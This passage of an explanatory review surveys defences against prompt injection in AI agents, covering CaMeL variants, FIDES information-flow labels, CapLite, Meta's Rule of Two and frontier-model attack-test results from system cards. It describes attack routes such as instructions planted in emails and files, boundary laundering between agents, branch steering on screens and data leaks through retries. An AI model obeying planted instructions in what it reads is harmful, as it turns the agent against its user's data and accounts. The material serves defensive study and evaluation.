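Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies in their tests, so the lost utility in their table comes from the way CaMeL plans. They attribute most of the failures to the agent committing to a plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can make an extra tool call when it finds something unexpected in an email, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already has a branch for that case.

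Some of the difficulty is easy to fix by documenting exactly what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output to see how it is organised, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for that output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this documentation to both benchmarks, as CaMeL's designers had done earlier, but it only has to be written once for each set of tools.

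Wrong data is harder to handle. On AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones. The main agent's program had no check for this, so it used the wrong data. A planner that could read the reply might have noticed the mismatch.

CaMeL also can't safely handle tasks in which the steps come from an email or file. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a user task told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents could in effect determine which tools ran. With CaMeL's policies switched off, two attacks then succeeded even though the interpreter followed the program correctly.

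A harness can instead call the planner again after each step while still hiding the tool results from it, as Microsoft's FIDES does. The planner can then adapt to the task's progress, but not to the contents of the hidden results.

### Policies and approvals

Turning on CaMeL's policies reduces its utility further. Garby and colleagues found that the policies halved its score on AgentDojo's banking tasks, though every attack then failed. When a payment's account number comes from a document, a policy can't determine whether the document is genuine, so a strict policy has to block the payment either way.

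Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's designers list among its limitations. Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to do this, since he has trouble with such rules himself despite two decades of work on application security.

Letting the agent's model write the rules is risky. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that does this, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. The rules the models wrote also blocked many legitimate actions.

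The CapLite design derives its policy from the tools' existing descriptions. Simple rules classify each tool by its verbs, such as "get" or "send", and each argument by what it controls. Before it reads any tool result, the model must commit to every action that changes something. The harness then allows such an action only if every recipient, amount, account or object it affects appears word for word in the user's request. If a value appears only in a tool result, the harness asks the user to confirm it.

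None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. It used 17,100 tokens per attempt, less than a fifth as many as CaMeL. It completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL but less than half as many as the undefended models. CapLite's plans contain no code, so they can't loop over a list or branch on what a tool returns. Some of the models that wrote good CaMeL programs therefore did worse with CapLite.

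In the invoice example, CapLite would ask the user to confirm both the accountant's address and the chosen file, since the request states neither exactly. This gives the user a chance to notice a fake bill, which CaMeL's policy would have let through, but the user has to answer two questions for a routine task. In their tests, Xu and colleagues left all such questions unanswered and counted those tasks as failures. These made up 8–12% of CapLite's failures.

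Willison warned in 2023 that users who have to approve everything will soon click "OK" without reading. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the same problem. Even experts make such mistakes. The security researcher Troy Hunt, for example, fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged. If the accountant in the example were not yet on the user's list, the harness would ask for approval whether or not there was an attack, and the user would have to compare the addresses to tell the difference.

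Nikolaou and colleagues try to catch problems before the program runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of all the paths it could take, then uses a standard verification tool to check each path against rules such as:

always ( send_email is called ⇒ the recipient is trusted )

In the invoice program, the quarantined model supplies the recipient, so the program would fail this rule's check before the harness had fetched any email. CaMeLoT then sends the privileged model an explanation of the failure and prompts it for a new plan, which might look up the address in the user's contacts instead. The user would not need to approve anything.

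CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring that any incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. CaMeL's policies can't easily express this because they apply to one call at a time. But a check made in advance can't use the actual values. It would reject the invoice program even if the address turned out to be correct, and its simplified treatment of loops can also lead it to reject safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's checks for anything that depends on actual values.

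### Leaks past the labels

A policy depends on accurate labels, but Garby and colleagues found two ways private information can escape CaMeL's labels.

One involves branches that don't run. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as wealthy, then removes the mark if the account balance is below some limit. CaMeL updates the mark's label only if the line that removes the mark runs. If the balance is high, the program skips that line and the mark still counts as public, although it reveals something about a private balance. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

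The other leak comes from retries. When a policy stops a program, software outside the interpreter may start another attempt, and nothing tracks what the failure revealed. One failure might reveal the answer to a single yes-or-no question about a secret, which is usually tolerable, but 14 such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since it has 10,000 possible values and 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

An attacker can exploit either leak only if the program has the right structure, and the privileged model writes its programs without seeing the attacker's text. The leaks are therefore probably less dangerous in practice than a fake invoice. But they mean that CaMeL's control of data is less complete than its design suggests.

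Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close these gaps. They proved that its programs have a property called noninterference. Let x and x′ be two sets of inputs that differ only in parts an observer isn't supposed to learn about. Then, apart from differences in whether the program finishes,

P(what the observer sees | x) = P(what the observer sees | x′).

The equation compares probabilities because a language model's output is partly random. The same property protects against untrusted text if x and x′ differ only in that text and the "observer" is the part of the system that takes sensitive actions. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the software that actually runs the agent.

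By design, the guarantee does not cover untrusted data that a program explicitly declares it will trust. The team's agent solved about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both after the agent's program had declared untrusted data trusted. These results are encouraging, but banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings, and declaring a document trusted is still the simplest way to follow its instructions.

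### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which causes a problem when the "user" is another agent. Suppose the assistant asks a separate mail agent to send the accountant a summary of today's messages, and includes the summary in its request. If a sentence that an attacker planted in one of the messages survives in the summary, the mail agent's privileged model reads it as part of the trusted request and may add a step to its plan in response.

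Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it explains every attack that still succeeded in their tests with CaMeL on each agent. They also showed that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data influence the system's plan. This holds even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

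Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two parts. One part contains the instruction, which the interpreter blocks if it depends on any tool output. The other contains named values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't see. The mail agent's privileged model would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, and would write the program without seeing either value.

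No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it reduced utility further for most models. Utility fell from 73.2% of tasks to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 42.3% to 26.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only about one point for Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL inherits the leak from branches that don't run because it uses CaMeL's interpreter, though it doesn't retry failed programs. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes requests from one other agent.

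### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type like a human user. CaMeL seems a poor fit for these agents because they normally look at the screen before each action. Two of CaMeL's original designers worked on the adaptation.

The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it writes a long program with branches for what might appear. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another model call uses the description to check a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The result determines which branch runs. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

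The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. With at most 15 steps per task, an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that software can grade. With CaMeL, it solved 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues emphasise the 57%, but a user would benefit from the extra attempts only if something could identify which one had worked and the failed ones did no harm.

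They also report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. To get that figure, they gave the protected agent three attempts and included 30 tasks that OSWorld automatically counts as successes. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software can grade, compared with 60 without protection.

The planner's quality mattered more than that of the model operating the screen. GPT-5 was the best of nine planners, solving 12 of 17 tasks. This suggests that better planners would recover some of the lost utility. The defended agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A version based on FIDES solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

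The attacker can still influence which planned branch runs, for instance by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner that the agent would close. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the click was already in the plan. Policies are also harder to apply to clicks, because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen, whereas a call to `send_email` has a fixed meaning.

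Foerster and colleagues tried checking the vision model's answer against the web page's underlying code and having a second model review it. Attacks got past both checks, and broader checks interfered with more legitimate tasks. Routine steps such as closing a banner were the easiest to exploit because one wrong answer was enough. The researchers expect a plan for something like a bank transfer to be harder to steer, since the attacker would have to cause several wrong answers that fit that plan.

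## Trust labels and restricted agent designs

Unlike CaMeL, which fixes the whole plan in advance, a harness can let the agent decide step by step, record where everything the agent reads came from, and check that record before each action. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. More simply, developers can build agents that lack some of the abilities an attacker needs.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

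With information-flow control, every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data may influence actions, and is usually either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label records who may see the data, either as a level such as "public" or "private" or as a list of permitted readers. When software combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, as in CaMeL. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is therefore untrusted.

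Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of such labels in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied them to language-model agents. The nine researchers, all at Microsoft, give two basic rules that a harness can check before a tool call:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
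- Data may go to a group of recipients only if every one of them is a permitted reader.

The first rule blocks prompt injection. The second limits the damage from a successful injection, because a hijacked agent still can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. A harness that enforces only the first rule can send private data to an outsider, but only when trusted text led to that decision, so the user presumably wanted it.

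Confidentiality labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, is curious about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

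The harness therefore won't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the harness could have sent the reply automatically.

### How one email affects a whole conversation

A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, and the harness can't determine which parts affected it. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output takes the most restrictive labels of anything in the context. The table shows how this rule affects the invoice example.

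| Step | Labels of the new text | Labels of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to forward the invoice | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The harness adds the accountant's entry from the user's contacts | Trusted, user only | Trusted, user only |
| The harness adds the stranger's email | Untrusted, user and stranger | Untrusted, user only |
| The model writes a call to email the accountant | Untrusted, user only | The harness blocks the call |

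The harness blocks the call even if the address is right and the stranger's email is harmless. Everything the model writes from then on is untrusted too, so one outside email prevents the assistant from sending any mail for the rest of the conversation.

Costa and colleagues cite a method that reduces this problem by identifying which messages influenced a reply and generating the reply again from those messages alone, so that the new reply takes only their labels. Their own system, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), instead tries to keep untrusted text out of the conversation.

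### How FIDES works

FIDES adds labels to the Dual LLM pattern, with its planning model and a second model for reading untrusted text. In the invoice example, it could work like this:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted text.
2. The planning model asks for today's mail. The harness compares the labels of each part of the result with those of the conversation. It might show the senders' addresses and the arrival times, if the mail system has verified them, but it replaces each subject, body and attachment with a variable name.
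3. The planning model asks the second model whether each email contains an invoice, and restricts the answer to yes or no. The harness enforces this restriction by preventing the second model from generating anything else.
4. The harness stores the answers in new variables, and the planning model asks to see them.
5. The planning model looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and writes a call to send her the right attachment, which it refers to by its variable name.
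6. The harness inserts the real attachment and checks the labels. A suitable policy would require trusted labels for the recipient and for the decision to send, but accept an untrusted attachment.

After the fourth step, the conversation contains answers that came from untrusted emails. FIDES therefore records each answer's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text can carry a complete instruction. A policy can allow actions that depend on a yes-or-no answer but block those that depend on untrusted free text. The stranger can still make the second model answer "yes" about a fake invoice, but can't use that answer to introduce a new task.

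The planning model may also open a variable and read its full text. Doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it plans again after every step and hides only data that would make the conversation's labels more restrictive. But its planner can read the attacker's text, so FIDES depends on its policy check, while CaMeL's fixed program protects the choice of actions even without policies.

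Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run, and let d and d′ be two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets. Then

what an outsider sees of g(d) = what an outsider sees of g(d′)

The tool calls are the same on both sides, so the property doesn't cover what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if an agent visits a public web page only when a confidential memo announces a merger, the visit could reveal the merger. LLMbda's noninterference property is stricter about such leaks. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as impractical because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything private.

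### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
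| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The FIDES paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent subject to the same checks. That comparison is a fair measure of what hiding the text achieves, but a developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an agent that has no checks. FIDES's task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that agent's.

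A better model reduced the performance loss from FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 16 points when both had label checks. Without checks, it trailed by 6.3 points, compared with 23.7 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted.

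A better model can't fix every failure, because the policy is meant to block some of these tasks. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 10% or fewer in the other two settings. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy then blocks payments.

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES. The researchers' count of zero means that no attack broke the policy. It excludes cases in which the harness blocked the call and cases in which the attacker got something the policy allowed, such as a Slack message with no link or private data.

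Two features of the test made that result easier to achieve. The researchers used a single static attack, and they labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. In a real mailbox, nobody knows in advance which fields an attacker will use. The researchers also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of the tested version because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't measure how well that part works.

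One banking task shows how the defence depends on its trust labels. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The harness hid the transactions' descriptions but showed their amounts, which counted as trusted. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends the user a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the change.

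### FIDES in Microsoft's developer tools

Microsoft added FIDES to Microsoft Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers have to switch it on and label their data sources. It was initially available only for Python, and Microsoft's documentation describes a version for its .NET platform as coming soon.

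By default, the released version hides untrusted tool results from the main model. When a call breaks the policy, the harness can block it or ask the user to approve it. A developer can also run FIDES without enforcement and use its log to see which calls it would have blocked.

According to Microsoft's announcement, output from tools that a developer forgets to label is treated as trusted and public by default, but the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. With the first default, one forgotten label lets an outsider's text pass as trusted. With either default, forgetting to label a source of private data could cause a leak.

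Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The agent's connection to GitHub can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This would stop a planted request in a public issue from making the agent post private code there. But an outsider's text would be labelled as trusted if someone copied it into a private repository. Microsoft acknowledges that the Copilot version covers only some tools.

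The announcement mentions some overhead on every tool call but gives no figure. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a median overhead of 0.04 milliseconds per request for a simpler design. Its software labels each part of a prompt as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a retrieved document, then checks the lower-ranked parts for forbidden phrases and imitations of role tags before the prompt reaches the model. In the test, it caught all 100 attacks and stopped none of the 50 harmless requests.

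Those results are weak evidence of security. Alam and colleagues wrote the test set themselves, and the software detects attacks by their wording, so an attacker could try different wording. The software has low overhead because it only searches text and doesn't track what the agent does with that text.

CapLite, which limits an agent's privileges to the values named in the user's request, has much better evidence behind it but reduces the number of completed tasks far more.

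### Six restricted designs

A developer who knows what an agent is for may not need labels. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They therefore ask which useful agents developers can make safe today. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

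- Action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. This rules out injection through tool results, but the agent can't do anything that depends on what a tool returns.
- Plan, then execute. The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Planted text can't add a call, though it can change the contents of one, such as the body of an email.
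- Map-reduce. A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which ordinary code or another model then combines with the rest. A malicious document can't affect how the agent reads the others, but it can get itself misclassified.
- Dual LLM. This is Willison's pairing of a privileged model with a quarantined one.
- Code, then execute. The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL.
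- Context minimisation. The harness deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount, for example, the harness can turn the request into a database search and delete it before the model writes its reply.

The invoice example suits map-reduce well because an instruction planted in a file can only cause that file to be mistaken for an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same thing by sending a fake invoice with no planted instruction.

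The suitable designs depend on the agent's job. For an email and calendar assistant, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests having the agent plan first, using the Dual LLM pattern, or having the agent write a complete program. For a software engineering agent, it suggests only the Dual LLM pattern. None of the six designs is much use for a general-purpose agent.

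### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many people assemble agents from ready-made tools without choosing a design. Willison (2025) warned them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

In practice, it is hard to be sure that one of the three is missing. A single email tool can supply all three, and GitHub's official connector for agents did. Even loading an image or showing the user a link counts as communication with the outside world.

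The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it processes untrusted inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta shows how an email assistant could drop or limit each property. To remove A, it reads only mail from trusted senders. To remove B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. To limit C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

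Willison welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, but he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Prompt injection*. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much to the user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

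Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. The developer now has to decide which systems matter, and may not realise that a system matters until an attacker uses it.

The other pairs carry risks too. An agent with A and B can give the user a false account of an email, and Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. An agent with B and C is exposed if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account.

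Counting properties per session could also miss an attack that spans two sessions. If an agent copies a planted request into its notes and a later session treats those notes as trusted, the later session appears to lack A. Integrity labels can prevent this if the harness keeps them on the notes, so that the later session still treats the notes as untrusted.

### What the policy leaves out

All these designs depend on somebody deciding what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it captures what the user wanted, and calls checking this an open research problem. In one of the paper's cases, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly exempted one, which gave attackers a way to steal secrets.

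Writing a policy is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for a fixed set of permissions. An agent's job changes with every request, so something has to turn each request into precise rules, and perhaps change them as the task develops.

The rules can exclude fewer actions when the user's request is broad. If the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the accountant, the harness can allow only one email to one address. If the user asks it to deal with today's mail, it may need to answer strangers, accept meetings and delete messages based on what the emails say. Requiring trusted input for these actions would make the task impossible, but allowing untrusted input would also let a stranger's planted request trigger them. Confidentiality labels could still keep a supplier's prices out of a reply to the stranger,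 but the harness can't use them to determine whether the user would have wanted to accept the stranger's meeting.

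## What attack tests of frontier models show

Developers publish the results of their attack tests in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The cards from summer 2026 report much lower attack success rates than earlier ones, but the rates vary widely with the attacks, the number of attempts, the agent's job and the developer's safeguards.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

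### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. It built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from these attacks, together with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses the first-quarter 2026 version, which has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a screen. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

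The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts, in per cent.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
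| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

Anthropic's rate fell by more than 60% in about two months, between the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5.

The gap between the companies is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference on these attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, and that would favour the competitors. But Anthropic chose both the benchmark and the attacks. It also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but warned against comparing the result, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had attacked that model.

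### From one attempt to fifteen

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against Sol. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 = 1 − 0.62 = 38%

The measured rate over 15 attempts was 20.0%, because the successes cluster in some scenarios. Suppose attacks worked 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never worked in the rest. A single attempt would succeed 0.22 × 0.14 = 3.1% of the time on average, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed with probability 0.22 × (1 − 0.86^15), or about 20%. The real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but this pattern would produce both of Sol's figures.

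An older model shows the same effect over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The last figure would be about 99% if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, so in some scenarios nearly every attempt must have failed.

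Successful attacks cluster in the kinds of work that attackers can exploit, so most users face a lower risk than the average success rate, and anyone whose agent does that work faces a higher one.

### Newer models and newer attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also uses Gray Swan's benchmark. On 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

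Sol has two published results, 20.0% and 27.0%, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's set also included attacks from April. The higher figure doesn't mean that Sol became weaker or that either company made a mistake.

This also means that Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. A crude adjustment would multiply Astra's result by the ratio of Sol's two results (8.5 × 20.0/27.0), giving 6.3%. That is still about three times Opus 5's rate, but the additional attacks may not have affected every model in the same proportion. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards.

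Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is more cautious, describing its results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it reports. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests evidently don't always improve together, since Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model tested for deliberate misuse, where the user asked for something harmful.

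In the newest result, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks on agents that operate a graphical screen. Google does not appear to have published a comparable figure for its new Gemini 4 Argon.

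### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tests its models separately on coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. For browsing, professional attackers get ten attempts at each of 129 simulated environments not used in training, and ordinary software checks whether each attack achieved its goal.

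The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before acting. "Protected" means that filters checked incoming tool results. For browsing, protection also included a check on outgoing tool calls, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode.

| Model | Coding | Coding, protected | Computer use | Computer use, protected | Browser | Browser, protected |
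|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 7.14 | 5.11 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 29.7 | 0 |

Attack success against Opus 4.8 depended heavily on the setting and the safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded more than four times as often in a browser as in coding, and at least one attack worked in 81 of the 129 browser environments. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs with at least the filters on incoming data, so its users never faced the 31.5% success rate measured without safeguards. A developer who builds a browser agent on the bare model does not have that protection.

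In a browser, the older Opus 4.8 with auto mode resisted attacks better than the newer Opus 5 without it, but in coding, Opus 5 without safeguards did better than Opus 4.8 with them. So neither better models nor better safeguards explain all of the progress. In computer use, the filters alone only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%.

A model's resistance in one setting also doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Sonnet 5 had the highest attack success rate of the four Claude models on the Gray Swan benchmark but the lowest in an unprotected browser. Mythos 5 did well everywhere except in the browser, where it was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Turning off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's rate to 17.44% in coding but lowered it to 17.8% in the browser.

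Opus 5's results in computer use were particularly uneven across scenarios, which the average obscures. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, an attempt worked about 7.5% of the time, so an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is reasonable for an attack on one chosen victim but, as Anthropic also notes, a single planted web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker can therefore reach thousands of agents without repeated attempts on any of them.

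The coding test is also less adaptive than the name "adaptive attacker" suggests, because Shade optimised its attacks against earlier models and Anthropic then transferred them to the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, some of Opus 5's advantage over it comes from facing attacks made for other models. In the computer-use test, Shade worked directly on the test scenarios. Anthropic has also offered outsiders money to attack its latest model in live bug bounties, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

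The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew attention to the zero in the table. The result is impressive, but 129 environments are too few to establish that the problem is solved. If attackers could break 2.3% of similar environments, a test of 129 would still find no failures about 5% of the time, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The result also depends on auto mode, without which attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 of the environments.

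### What each developer discloses

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results from the same family of outside tests, but they differ in how much detail they give.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Safeguards in the Gray Swan test | Off | On |
| Results by setting | Separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing | One figure for coding, computer use and tool use |
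| Effect of safeguards | With and without | Not separated |
| Source of the company's other attacks | Shade and professional attackers | GPT-Red |
| Direct injection | Not in the injection results | 99.99% resisted |

Anthropic's results are more useful to someone choosing a product because they separate the effect of the model from that of its safeguards. Anthropic also reports how many scenarios the attackers broke. Without that count, readers would not see that Opus 5 was weak in one computer-use scenario. VentureBeat similarly singled out the Opus 4.8 system card for reporting prompt injection results by setting.

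OpenAI tests its models with attacks from GPT-Red, the attacking model it also uses for adversarial training. In these tests, Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect injections, compared with 3.77% for Sol, an improvement of about 18-fold. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. OpenAI averages over single attempts while Gray Swan allows 15, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the two improvements suggests that OpenAI's training helps most against attacks like those from GPT-Red.

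OpenAI and Anthropic have both retired older tests because their models scored too well for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI dropped two, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", as saturated. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, on which its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it makes results harder to compare over time. For example, the 63% for Opus 4.5 on an old benchmark can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5 on the current one.

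Google has disclosed less information that allows comparison. VentureBeat compared what the three companies had published up to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and found that all of them used outside testers. Google listed the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but customers can't learn from that list how often attacks succeed.

### What the rates can establish

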